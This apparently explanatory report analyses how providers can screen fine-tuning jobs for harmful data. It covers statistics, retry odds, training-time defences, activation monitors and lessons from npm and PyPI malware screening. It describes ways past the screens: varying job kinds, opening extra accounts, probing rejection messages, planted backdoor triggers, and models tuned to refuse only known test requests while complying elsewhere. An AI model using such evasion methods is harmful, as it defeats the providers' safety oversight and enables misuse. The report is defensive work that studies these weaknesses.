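Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that checks that judge each training row or each answer separately cannot catch every harmful job. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports that moderation classifiers block far less of the harmful material when it sits inside otherwise ordinary rows.

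A pattern can be obvious across a whole file and invisible in any row. Suppose half of all honest answers have some harmless feature, such as opening with a greeting, and a file of 1,000 rows has it in 550. Nobody could object to any of those rows. But if each row had an even chance of having the feature, the count would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8, so

z = (550 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 3.2

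An excess this large occurs by chance in fewer than one file in 1,000. File length matters a great deal, because the same excess of five percentage points gives a z-score of only 1 in a file of 100 rows.

The calculation takes for granted that the honest rate is 50%. In practice, a provider would have to know what honest customers submit, and their files differ from one another much more than random samples would. A shop's support answers may nearly always open with a greeting and a programmer's almost never. If the share varies between honest files with a standard deviation of 10 points, the z-score becomes

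z = 0.05 / √(0.0158² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.5

and the file looks unremarkable.

The provider also doesn't know which feature to count. If it counts 1,000 unrelated features, an honest submitter's file will exceed 3.2 on an average of about 0.8 of them by chance, even with a perfect reference. Raising the cut-off to 4.3 reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 1%, but the check then detects a five-point excess only in files with more than about 1,800 rows.

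The best reference for comparison is probably a collection of accepted files from similar businesses. The collection may contain harmful files that earlier checks missed, and customers may object to the provider keeping their data, although the provider could store counts instead of rows. The starting model's answers to the same prompts are easier to get, but honest customers pay for fine-tuning because they want different answers, so some difference from the starting model is normal.

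Some existing methods look at more than one row at a time. Chen and colleagues' forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* reads a sample of rows and describes what a model would learn from them together. The summaries in Egler and colleagues' experiment cover the whole file, but they are mainly meant to find individual rows that look suspicious, so they could miss a pattern made up of rows that are each harmless.

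Providers can also check the tuned model, because training adds up the effects of all the rows. *CANARY* (2026) proposes a check that examines the model's hidden states, its internal activations, and gives one verdict on the whole model without needing labelled examples of harm. The paper argues that tests of the answers miss jobs in which only 1% to 5% of the data is harmful, and that harmful training detectably changes the hidden states before it affects the answers. This last claim agrees with the early rise of the toxic persona feature in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

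### Three attempts at a 56.2% screen

If a screen catches 56.2% of harmful jobs and each attempt is independent, it has a 0.562³, or about 18%, chance of catching three in a row. A submitter who tries three times therefore gets at least one job through 82% of the time, and one who tries ten times does so 99.7% of the time. To reduce the three-attempt success rate to 10%, the screen would have to catch 96.5% of harmful jobs.

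If the provider closes the account at the first detection, the submitter succeeds only if the first job passes, which happens 43.8% of the time. But an honest customer who submits many jobs will eventually trigger a false alarm. The table compares three rules.

| Account closes after | Harmful job gets through within three attempts | Honest customer loses the account within 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|
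| First flag | 44% | 18% |
| Second flag | 68% | 1.7% |
| Third flag | 82% | 0.1% |

*Calculated for a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, with independent results.*

No row is good for both groups. A provider could instead suspend fine-tuning at the first flag and have a person review the job before deciding whether to close the account. This would prevent further attempts without automatically punishing customers for false alarms.

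Real attempts aren't independent. If someone keeps submitting the same kind of job, a check that caught it once will probably catch it again, so the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is lower than 82%. If the check always catches some kinds and never catches others, three attempts at the same kind are no more likely to succeed than one. Varying the kind of job raises the chance. A screen that catches three kinds 90%, 60% and 18.6% of the time averages 56.2%, but if someone submits one job of each kind, at least one gets through 90% of the time.

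The auditor's score also varies between audits of the same job, so an unchanged file might fail once and pass later. A provider can prevent this by storing the first verdict and applying it to every later submission of the file. If the provider compared rows instead of whole files, it could also apply the verdict to lightly edited copies.

Closing accounts does little if the submitter can easily open another. Someone with three accounts gets three first attempts, which brings the chance of success back to 82%. Identity checks make each new account harder to get. The AI Security Institute classes measures that keep attackers out altogether as access safeguards, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assesses account banning separately before combining it with the red team's results. Neither gives a figure for fine-tuning services, so the case for identity checks rests mainly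 on the three-account calculation above.

Linking related jobs helps with both retries and patterns across rows. Four files of 250 rows, each with the harmless feature in 55% of rows, would pass separately with z-scores of about 1.6, but their combined z-score is 3.2. Linking is especially important when a customer trains one model in several rounds. However, shared rows alone are weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, because thousands of unrelated customers may use rows from Alpaca or another public dataset.

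### What to tell a rejected customer

Rejection messages vary in detail, which affects how much they help honest customers and adaptive submitters. Microsoft's sample message lists only the harm categories. The message Ayala received also included the line numbers of some offending rows, which is much more useful to someone with a large file.

Submitters learn little from being told which lines were flagged when the rows are openly violent or hateful, since they can score their own rows with a public moderation tool. They learn more when the screen uses a private method. If a test across the whole file finds an unusual pattern, for example, naming it would show the submitter exactly what to even out. A provider could therefore give full details for openly harmful content and send less obvious cases to a reviewer, who can ask the customer for an explanation.

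Vague rejection messages offer little protection unless the provider also limits retries. OpenAI's customers have already tried to find out which rows were causing a rejection by submitting parts of their files. If attempts are unlimited, vague messages make things harder for honest customers, while a patient submitter still gets the information.

Behavioural tests need more secrecy. If a provider always uses the same published requests, a tuned model can learn to refuse those and still comply with others. If the provider instead drew 330 requests at random from a private pool of 10,000, each request would have a 3.3% chance of appearing in the next test. The evidence for varying the tests is indirect. It comes from the difference in success between fixed and adaptive attacks on other defences, and from Dubiński and colleagues' models, which behaved well on standard questions and badly on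 others.

A test can also work without a list of known attacks. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter often identified covert compliance with encoded requests, even though its training included neither encoded text nor models trained to stop refusing.

A provider can keep a test from customers and still share it with others. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers may withhold some sensitive details but still wants outsiders to examine the evidence. Without outside review, a provider might not discover that its private test is weak.

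### Training that resists harmful data

A provider controls the training as well as the checks, so it can try to make harmful rows less effective. This could reduce the damage from jobs that the data screen misses.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, do this in two stages. Before any customer uses the starting model, they train it so that small changes in its weights barely affect its loss on harmful examples. Harmful rows then produce small gradients and have less influence on later training. During the customer's job, the method also gives each row a weight based on the score

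r = log [ p(target answer | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt) ]

A row's weight is e^(r/τ) divided by the sum of e^(r/τ) over all rows in the batch, where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. For example, a batch might contain one ordinary row and one harmful row, with τ = 1. If the model assigns the target answer 20 times the probability of a refusal on the ordinary row, and one-fifth the probability of a refusal on the harmful row, the weights are 20/20.2 (99%) and 0.2/20.2 (1%).

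Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, with harmful rows making up 20% of the data. The average share of harmful answers across four tasks fell from 33.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 7.0%, and accuracy on the customer's task rose slightly. The rate was below 1.5% on three of the tasks but 24.2% on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Protection also weakened at high learning rates, which make each training step larger.

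Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, use the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word fragment draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one fragment, usually the first. Some do this more for harmful answers than for refusals, and Liu and colleagues found that more heads did so as the share of harmful training data increased. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

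penalty = λ × average over heads of max(0, d)

Here d is a head's share of attention on that fragment for harmful answers minus its share for refusals, and λ sets the strength. With 10% harmful rows, the method cut Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 27.6% to 8.9% and added about three minutes to an 11-minute job. It also lowered the rate from 15.1% to 5.5% when the data was all ordinary mathematics, so honest customers would benefit too.

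Harmful answers rose to 23.3% at ten times the usual learning rate. Accuracy on the customer's task also collapsed, which would deter an honest customer but perhaps not a malicious one. A provider can avoid this problem by setting the learning rate rather than letting the customer choose it.

Both teams trained on openly harmful rows mixed with ordinary ones, and a data screen could remove many of the harmful rows. Antibody's weighting would probably do little about rows that look harmless, because nothing in them would lead the model to favor a refusal over the answer given. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* proposes a method that works on individual word fragments instead of whole rows. The method preserved refusals both when the harmful material was in separate rows and when it was inside ordinary ones.

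Independent tests can give less encouraging results. Lisa is an older method that alternates between the customer's rows and safety examples during training. Both teams used it for comparison, and Li and colleagues tested it separately:

| Experiment | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 33.6% | 15.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 14.8% |
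| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 89.0% | 78.5% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 77.5% |

*The experiments used different data and settings, so the reduction within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.*

Lisa cut harmful answers by roughly half in the first two experiments but by only about an eighth in Li and colleagues' test. Antibody and Surgery may be more robust, but they need the same kind of independent test.

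Li and colleagues also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks at another. They planted a trigger through the training data, then tried to repair the model by removing the weights most associated with harm. The trigger's success rate fell from 84% to 44% on one of five models. The other four showed no improvement, and on one of them the rate rose from 64% to 98%. They also tested three methods of hardening a model before fine-tuning, which gave almost no protection against later edits to its weights. Customers of a hosted service can't make such edits, so the failed repairs matter more to a provider. All these models had four billion parameters or fewer, and several had no safety training to restore.

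### Monitoring after release

A submitter can benefit from a planted trigger only by sending it in a real prompt, so the provider no longer has to guess the trigger once the tuned model is in use. Antivirus companies monitor programs on users' machines for much the same reason.

Youstra and colleagues compared three ways to monitor prompts to a tuned model. The first was to have an unmodified frontier model look for harmful or encoded requests. The second was to ask the tuned model itself, which understands the encoding but may have learned from the submitter's data to give the wrong verdict. The third was a probe on the tuned model's activations. The probe had the best detection rate at every false-alarm rate and needed little extra computation. They trained it on activations from several tuned models, and it also worked on others.

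Monitors of this type may depend on refusals more than they appear to. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines an earlier monitor that learns from examples of harmful and harmless requests. In 14 of 15 models, at least 95% of the harmful examples were requests that the model had refused, so the monitor couldn't learn to distinguish harm from refusal. If a monitor has learned to detect when the model is about to refuse, it may stop working when fine-tuning removes the refusals. A provider should therefore test its monitor on tuned models that comply with harmful requests, as Youstra and colleagues did.

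Monitoring each answer separately has the same limitation as screening each row, and Youstra and colleagues didn't test their probes on jobs designed to exploit that limitation. A provider can look for patterns across all of a customer's requests and answers, but it again needs to know what honest use looks like.

When monitoring confirms a harmful job, the provider has the training file and the prompts that revealed the behaviour. It can search earlier submissions for similar files, retest the models trained on them and add the new kind of job to its tests.

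## How do package registries screen uploads at scale?

A package registry is a public store of reusable code, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python. Anyone with an account can publish a package, and other people's computers download it automatically when they install something that depends on it. Like a fine-tuning provider, a registry has to decide which files from strangers are safe to pass on, but it handles far more files and its mistakes are public.

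### Many uploads, few of them malicious

PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files, 130,000 new projects and 2,000 malware reports that year. By April 2026, developers were creating 700 to 800 projects a day, about twice the 2025 average. The npm registry is larger. In April 2026, GitHub, which runs npm, wrote that it receives over 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of which contain malicious code.

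Outside companies count far fewer malicious packages than GitHub does. According to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026), the security company ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 in 2025, 90% of them on npm. That is about 25 a day on npm, compared with the hundreds GitHub reports. GitHub may count each version separately, or remove many packages before anyone else sees them. On PyPI, ReversingLabs found 891 malicious packages, down from 1,575 the year before.

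Some malicious packages survive for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight npm packages since August 2023.

### How well do the scanners work?

In *Bad Snakes*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023) asked PyPI's administrators what they would need from an automatic malware scanner. The administrators considered even a 0.01% false-alarm rate too high, which would be roughly one false alarm a day at PyPI's 2025 volume of about 10,700 files a day. *Bad Snakes* tested several scanners, including PyPI's own malware checks, and found false-alarm rates between 15% and 97%. At the 2025 volume, even the lowest rate would flag about 1,600 harmless files a day. Stricter thresholds reduced the false alarms, but the scanners then caught too little malware to be useful.

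Researchers have tried to improve screening by combining several kinds of evidence. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan et al., 2020) describes a pipeline that checks a package's metadata, reads its code, runs it, and passes suspicious packages to a person. Duan and colleagues applied it to more than a million packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry, and reported 339 as malicious, of which the registries confirmed 278. The Open Source Security Foundation's Package Analysis project focuses on running packages. It installs new ones in a sandbox and records the files they open, the commands they run and the addresses they contact. *DONAPI* (2024) also combines reading and running code, and its developers confirmed 325 malicious npm packages.

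Amalfi, a system for npm, reduces false alarms in a different way. Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, designed it in three steps:

1. Classifiers trained on known packages flag the suspicious ones.
2. If a flagged package links to its public source code, Amalfi rebuilds it from that source. A package that matches its source is usually harmless, so Amalfi drops the flag.
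3. A text comparison looks for copies of known malware that the classifiers missed.

The second step works because attackers often add malicious code only to the published package, where fewer people look.

Three research teams have run their scanners on large batches of real packages:

| Scanner | Packages checked | Malicious | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalfi | 96,287 npm versions, one week | 95 | Not listed here |
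| MalGuard | 64,348 PyPI packages, 39 days | 113 | 31 |
| One Detector Fits All | 91,949 PyPI packages, 37 days | About 92 | About 74 |

The last two rows come from *MalGuard* (2025) and *One Detector Fits All* (2025). In all three tests, the scanner found one or two malicious packages per thousand. A detection rate can't be calculated for any of the tests because nobody knows how many malicious packages the scanners missed.

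MalGuard's false-alarm rate was about 0.05%, five times the rate that PyPI's administrators rejected, but this came to less than one false alarm a day, few enough for one person to review. Of the 31 harmless packages it flagged, 25 were test demos that downloaded files or started other programs, and 6 were pranks.

Those demos illustrate the general problem that harmless and malicious packages call the same system functions. For example, the function that starts a build tool can also give an attacker remote control. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 npm scanners handle this problem, using 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages.

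The best scanner, IntelGuard, scored 96% on F1, which combines precision and detection rate. It gives a language model relevant entries from a collection of over 8,000 threat reports, and the model checks whether the code's behaviour matches the package's stated purpose. Another scanner, SocketAI, used the same model to check the code alone, and its detection rate was 49 percentage points lower. GuardDog, which uses no language model and traces how sensitive data moves through the code, scored 93% on F1.

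These scores probably overstate how well the scanners would work on a real registry, because almost half of the test packages were malicious. The comparison may also favour GuardDog, because Guo and colleagues used it and another scanner to find the suspicious code that their experts reviewed. The experts rejected 1,367 of the 7,787 packages that earlier datasets and security advisories had listed as malicious, so a scanner trained on the original lists would have learned from many wrong labels.

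Scanners that read only code could not detect about 21% of the malware, because the attack was elsewhere, such as in the package's configuration file. The best combination of scanners reached an F1 score of 97%, one point above IntelGuard alone. Adding a second scanner helped if it caught malware that the first one missed and added few false alarms. This mattered more than whether the two scanners used different methods. A second scanner with many false alarms could make the results worse than using a good scanner alone.

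Some scanners also did worse on newer malware. One classifier's performance fell from 87% on malware from 2021 to 39% on malware from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that the newer malware was simpler and looked more like ordinary code. About 80% of the malware in their collection did not try to evade detection, which they attribute to the lack of a mandatory scan before publication. If they are right, evasion should become more common now that npm has introduced such a scan.

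### Reports, quarantine and proof of origin

Registries get much of their information from outsiders. Vu and colleagues found that independent security researchers regularly scan PyPI and report malware to its administrators. They can do this because the packages are public. Researchers can also tolerate more false alarms from their scanners than a registry can from its own, because they can discard them before sending a report. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days.

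Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators mainly responded to reports by deleting the whole project, which they could rarely undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes an alternative in which nobody can install the project and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. This lets PyPI act before it is certain, which was important because it had one full-time security employee. By the end of the year, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects. They restored one, whose owner had corrected a breach of the rules on hidden code, and removed the rest.

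PyPI has since automated part of the process, so reports from trusted researchers can trigger a quarantine without an administrator. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives times for two attacks on established packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. In both cases, attackers used stolen credentials to publish versions that stole more credentials.

| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
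| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |
| Quarantined by | Administrators | Automatic system |

*From PyPI. The LiteLLM total differs by a minute because of rounding.*

Automation didn't make the telnyx response faster, because the system still had to wait for enough reports. LiteLLM's popularity probably helped, since 13 users reported the package. But its popularity also increased the damage, as the malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times before the quarantine.

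PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes a developer's computer ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. Both attacks ended long before a three-day cooldown would have expired. In October, GitHub announced a firewall that lets companies impose a similar rule on npm packages. Zorz (2026), in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*, reports that companies can choose the length of the delay. Urgent security fixes need an exception, since a cooldown would delay them too.

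Registries can also verify where a package comes from. With trusted publishing, an approved build system uploads the package using a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent credential to steal. More than 50,000 PyPI projects used it by the end of 2025, and it accounted for over 20% of that year's uploads. GitHub notes that when a project suddenly stops using trusted publishing, researchers treat the change as a reason to check whether someone has stolen its credentials.

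### The Shai-Hulud worm

In autumn 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm tested most of these defences on npm. It arrived in new versions of popular packages. When a developer installed one, a script searched the computer for credentials. If it found any for npm, the worm could use them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages, so it kept spreading through accounts with good records.

According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company was notified of the worm on 14 September. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the malware. GitHub hasn't published the time from first upload to removal, so its response time can't be compared with PyPI's.

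A second wave followed in November. According to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), the attackers had changed the worm in response to the defences. It now delivered its malicious code in stages that were harder to detect and behaved differently on automated build systems. Infected packages also had version numbers that made them look like routine updates. ReversingLabs counted over 1,000 packages compromised across the two waves.

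GitHub then made a series of changes, most of which interrupt the worm's spread instead of detecting its code:

| Change in 2026 | Month | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers can require a person to approve each new version, using two-factor authentication | May | Publishing with stolen credentials |
| Important accounts can't publish for 72 hours after an email change or use of a recovery code | June | Taking over an account |
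| The npm software stops running installation scripts by default | June | Running malware during installation |
| GitHub's update tool waits three days before suggesting a routine new version | July | Spreading before anyone notices |
| npm scans each package before anyone can install it | July | Publishing malware that the scanner recognises |

*The first four are from a list that GitHub published in July.*

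The last change is the closest to what fine-tuning providers do. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm now scans a package, then publishes it, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The scan usually takes about five minutes but can take 15 or more. Publishers may be able to appeal if npm blocks their package.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but notes that npm already scanned every package after publication. GitHub had said that a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted on it, because a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate packages a day. OpenSourceMalware argues that no team could do this in five minutes, so npm must now be blocking packages automatically. That doesn't quite follow, since npm can still hold doubtful packages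 for longer. But GitHub hasn't published a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or how long appeals take, so outsiders can't tell how well the new system works.

OpenSourceMalware also expects the five-minute limit to rule out any serious attempt to run the packages, but doing so seems more feasible than that. Running 30,000 packages a day for two minutes each would take about 42 sandboxes operating continuously. In Küchler and colleagues' experiments, two minutes was enough to see nearly all the code that malware executed. Two-minute runs would still miss code that waits for a particular condition.

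Later attacks exposed weaknesses in the new defences. On 4 August, a week after GitHub announced the scan, attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account and released a related worm. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the worm compromised more than 430 packages. The attackers put the malicious files into the project's source code and used its normal release process, so the infected packages had valid proof of origin. Amalfi's rebuilding step would probably have cleared them too, because they matched their source. GitHub hadn't said when the scan would start, so it may not have been running yet.

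npm's scanner was running in September, when four packages got through with a worm that attackers had already used in May. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the file was identical to the earlier one, with the same hash, and that security companies had been able to detect it for months. Four packages are too small a share of npm's uploads to give a meaningful failure rate. Still, even the simplest kind of match can fail, so a registry or a fine-tuning provider should regularly resubmit known harmful files to check that its scanner still catches them.

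### What works for fine-tuning?

Quarantine should work better for fine-tuning than it does for packages. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM only after thousands of people had downloaded it, but a provider can hold a tuned model before anyone has used it. The customer has already waited for training, often for most of an hour, so a short hold adds little to the wait. Microsoft's and OpenAI's documentation describes models as either passing or failing. A provider could add a third outcome, like npm's manual review, for models that an auditing agent scores in the middle of its scale.

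A provider would need to keep enough evidence for the reviewer, and Microsoft's policy of storing only the verdict would prevent that. It should also expect to release a larger share of its held jobs than PyPI did of its quarantined projects. PyPI restored only one of 140, but people had reported those projects as malware, and automatic checks on customers' data would flag many more honest submissions.

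Outside review is much harder for a fine-tuning provider to copy. Researchers found the problems in LiteLLM and telnyx because they could download the packages, but a customer's training file may contain medical records or trade secrets, and only that customer can use the tuned model. If the provider's checks miss a harmful job, there are no outside researchers to notice. The customer's own users might report bad answers, but a malicious customer may be the model's only user.

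Providers have some partial substitutes. They could give outside auditors confidential access to a sample of jobs, or let researchers test the screen by submitting harmful jobs, as Egler and colleagues did with OpenAI's service. Providers could also exchange hashes of harmful files, which would reveal little about the data. But a hash matches only an exact copy, so this would miss edited files. Guo and colleagues also found 1,367 mislabelled packages, which is a reason to review a shared list before using it to block customers.

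New packages are safer to install after a three-day cooldown because researchers and less cautious users have had a chance to find problems. A cooldown has no value for a tuned model unless someone uses or tests the model during that time. The provider would learn more from ten minutes of extra tests than from leaving the model untouched for three days.

Proof of origin and a customer's history are useful but limited. A provider usually knows which account submitted a file, and requiring two-factor authentication before a training job would make stolen credentials less useful. But Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop spread through trusted accounts. A company with years of harmless jobs can also submit a harmful file if someone breaks into its account or slips rows into its data. A good record might justify a faster review, but it shouldn't exempt a customer from the checks.

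The npm registry's dual-use policy (npm, 2026) also asks publishers to declare software that looks malicious but has a legitimate purpose, such as tools for testing a company's security, and to include a file describing that purpose. The declaration can trigger additional scanning and doesn't guarantee publication. Later versions must keep the declaration unless npm's staff agree to remove it. OpenSourceMalware objects that attackers will never declare anything, so the extra work falls on honest developers.

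That objection is weaker for fine-tuning, because a provider can test whether a declaration is true. Ayala's dataset contained violent messages because it was meant to train a classifier. A customer in that position could declare that the model should output only labels. The provider could then train the model and check that it outputs only labels and still refuses harmful requests. IntelGuard's success also suggests that an auditor would do better with a stated purpose and a library of known harmful jobs for comparison, although nobody seems to have tested this on fine-tuning data.

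The false-alarm rates that registries demand don't transfer directly to fine-tuning, because the acceptable rate depends on volume. *One Detector Fits All* reports that its scanner gave about two false alarms a day on PyPI when tuned to a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and only 1.24 a day at a large software company that used 1,596 packages when tuned to 10%. A provider with 100 fine-tuning jobs a day could accept a 1% false-alarm rate and still review every flagged job by hand.

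However, each of those false alarms may matter more than a registry's would. Publishing on npm or PyPI is free, and a wrongly held package usually means a late release. A fine-tuning customer has prepared data, waited for training and perhaps promised a product to someone else. Even if the provider refunds the job, the customer has no model. If a provider holds more submissions than a registry would, it therefore also has to resolve them quickly.

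## What does screening cost, and who bears the false alarms?

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, 10 of them harmful, and checks each one with an auditing agent that has a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Egler and colleagues measured both rates, but the number of jobs and the harmful share are assumptions. Nobody seems to have published the real share for a fine-tuning service. The assumed share, one in 1,000, is close to what scanners have found on package registries.

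### Most flags fall on honest customers

The agent flags 10 × 0.562 = 5.6 harmful jobs and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 honest ones. Its precision is therefore 5.6 out of 105.5, or 5.3%, which means that about 19 of every 20 flagged customers have done nothing wrong.

A flag here multiplies the odds that a job is harmful by 56, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That is strong evidence, but because the odds start at 1 to 999, they rise only to about 1 to 18. The result therefore depends heavily on the base rate. The last column below assumes that a person spends half an hour on each flag, at $100 an hour.

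| Harmful jobs per 10,000 | Harmful jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Precision | Review cost per harmful job caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% | $8,946 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% | $939 |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% | $138 |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% | $58 |

Reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching more harmful jobs does. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, catching every harmful job would give the agent a precision of 9.1%, while halving its false-alarm rate instead would give 10.1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.056%. To show that an agent's rate is that low, a provider would need to audit about 5,300 varied honest jobs without a false alarm, whereas Egler and colleagues used five honest datasets.

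Lowering the agent's cut-off isn't worthwhile at this base rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent caught 60.1% of harmful jobs, which in the example means catching 0.4 more harmful jobs a month and putting 400 more honest customers under suspicion. The panel of ten auditors and a reviewer may be a better option, since it caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms in 100 audits. However, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%, or 300 honest jobs a month.

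### The price of an audit

Egler and colleagues' simple audit, in which the agent could only view training rows and question the models, took about 24 turns and several minutes. It cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 for their average fine-tuning job, and caught 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The 56.2% detection rate came from an audit with more tools, which takes longer and costs more. Egler and colleagues don't give its price, but list prices allow a rough estimate.

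Companies charge for fine-tuning by the token, a word fragment. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists training for GPT-4.1 at $25 per million tokens. At that price, a $120 job covers 4.8 million tokens, enough for three passes through a 1.6-million-token file.

| Part of the audit | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing rows and questioning the models | As measured | $1.00 |
| Summaries of the whole file | Claude 3 Haiku reads 1.6 million tokens at $0.25 per million | $0.40 |
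| Three runs of 330 harmful requests | Tuned GPT-4.1 writes 300 tokens per answer at $12 per million | $3.56 |
| Reading the answers | Claude Sonnet 4 reads them once at $3 per million | $0.89 |
| Total | | $5.85 |

*Estimated from prices listed by OpenAI and, for October 2025, by Anthropic.*

Grading the answers would add a little to the cost, and a provider that runs its own models would pay less than list price. The calculations below use $6.

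Newer auditors cost about as much as the one in the experiment. For every model in the next table, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so the price of an audit is proportional to the model's token prices if the number of tokens stays the same.

| Auditor | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Simple audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3 | $15 | $1.00 |
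| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.67 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $1.33 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $2.67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $2.67 |

*Prices from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.*

The number of tokens will probably change. *Claude Sonnet 5 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5 uses about 30% more tokens than its predecessor for the same text, and generates many more when set to think harder. If Sonnet 5.5 tokenizes text the same way, the $0.67 audit would cost $0.87 before any extra thinking. Even with the most expensive models on the list, a simple audit would cost only about 2% of a $120 job.

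### Small jobs

Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with a ten-row fine-tuning job that cost less than $0.20. The $1 audit costs more than five times as much as that job, and the $6 audit more than thirty times as much. A provider can't solve this by exempting small jobs, because a submitter could then avoid the audit by keeping the file short.

Training has also become cheap on some services. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4.1, on the Tinker service. At that price, the 4.8 million tokens that cost $120 at OpenAI would cost $2.11, about a third of the price of a $6 audit. Low prices aren't entirely new. When Microsoft began charging for training by the token in 2024, its example was a GPT-3.5 Turbo job that took an hour and a half and cost $1.08, according to hubsite365's *New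 Token-Based Pricing Model for Enhanced AI Training*. Microsoft has since added a tier that halves the price of training.

If jobs average $120, the provider in the example earns $1.2 million a month, and auditing every job at $6 each costs 5% of that. Large customers can then cover the audits of small ones at little extra cost. If jobs average $2.11, monthly revenue is about $21,000 and the audits cost $60,000. A provider of cheap training would have to either audit only some of the jobs or charge a fixed fee per job, which would fall mainly on students and small organisations trying something out.

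An auditor can view every row of a short file of ten rows, so the summaries take almost no work. But testing the tuned model takes as many requests as testing one trained on a million rows.

### Paying before or after training

Unlike a data screen, a behavioural test can reject a job only after training. If a provider rejects 1% of its $120 jobs at that point and doesn't charge for them, it loses an average of $1.20 per submitted job, more than the simple audit costs.

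Nearly all of that loss comes from honest customers. In the example, the wrongly flagged jobs are worth about $12,000 a month and the harmful ones about $670. Even a perfect data screen that stopped all ten harmful jobs before training would save only $1,200 a month, or 12 cents per submitted job. These figures are prices, and the provider's own costs are presumably lower. As long as harmful jobs are rare, saving on training is a weak reason to read the data first. A better reason is that the provider can learn from the data what to test.

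A provider that rejects every flagged job gives up $120 each time. If it pays $50 for a human review instead, the job turns out to be honest about 95% of the time and the provider can keep the $120, so each review recovers $114 on average. Review is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $114, even before counting customers who would leave after a wrongful rejection. This slightly overstates the benefit, because an honest customer's model may have lost its refusals and need retraining.

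When a data screen flags a file, the provider also has to decide whether to delay training until the review is over. Suppose the screen's precision is the same 5.3% and the job costs $120. If training goes ahead, the provider wastes an average of 0.053 × $120, or about $6, per flagged job. Honest customers, who are most of those flagged, lose no time, and the reviewer can also test the tuned model. This seems worth $6, provided that nobody outside the provider can use the model until the review is over.

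### A layered system

A provider can cut the cost of auditing by putting a cheap data screen in front of the agent, as antivirus companies do with their sandboxes. Let π be the base rate. The screen sends on a share d₁ of harmful jobs and f₁ of honest ones, and the audit then flags d₂ and f₂ of those it receives. If the three layers cost c₁, c₂ and c₃ per job, then:

- share of jobs audited: a = πd₁ + (1 − π)f₁
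- share of jobs reviewed by a person: r = πd₁d₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂
- cost per submitted job: C = c₁ + a·c₂ + r·c₃
- share of all jobs that are harmful and get through: m = π(1 − d₁d₂)

This assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly, so it slightly flatters every arrangement.

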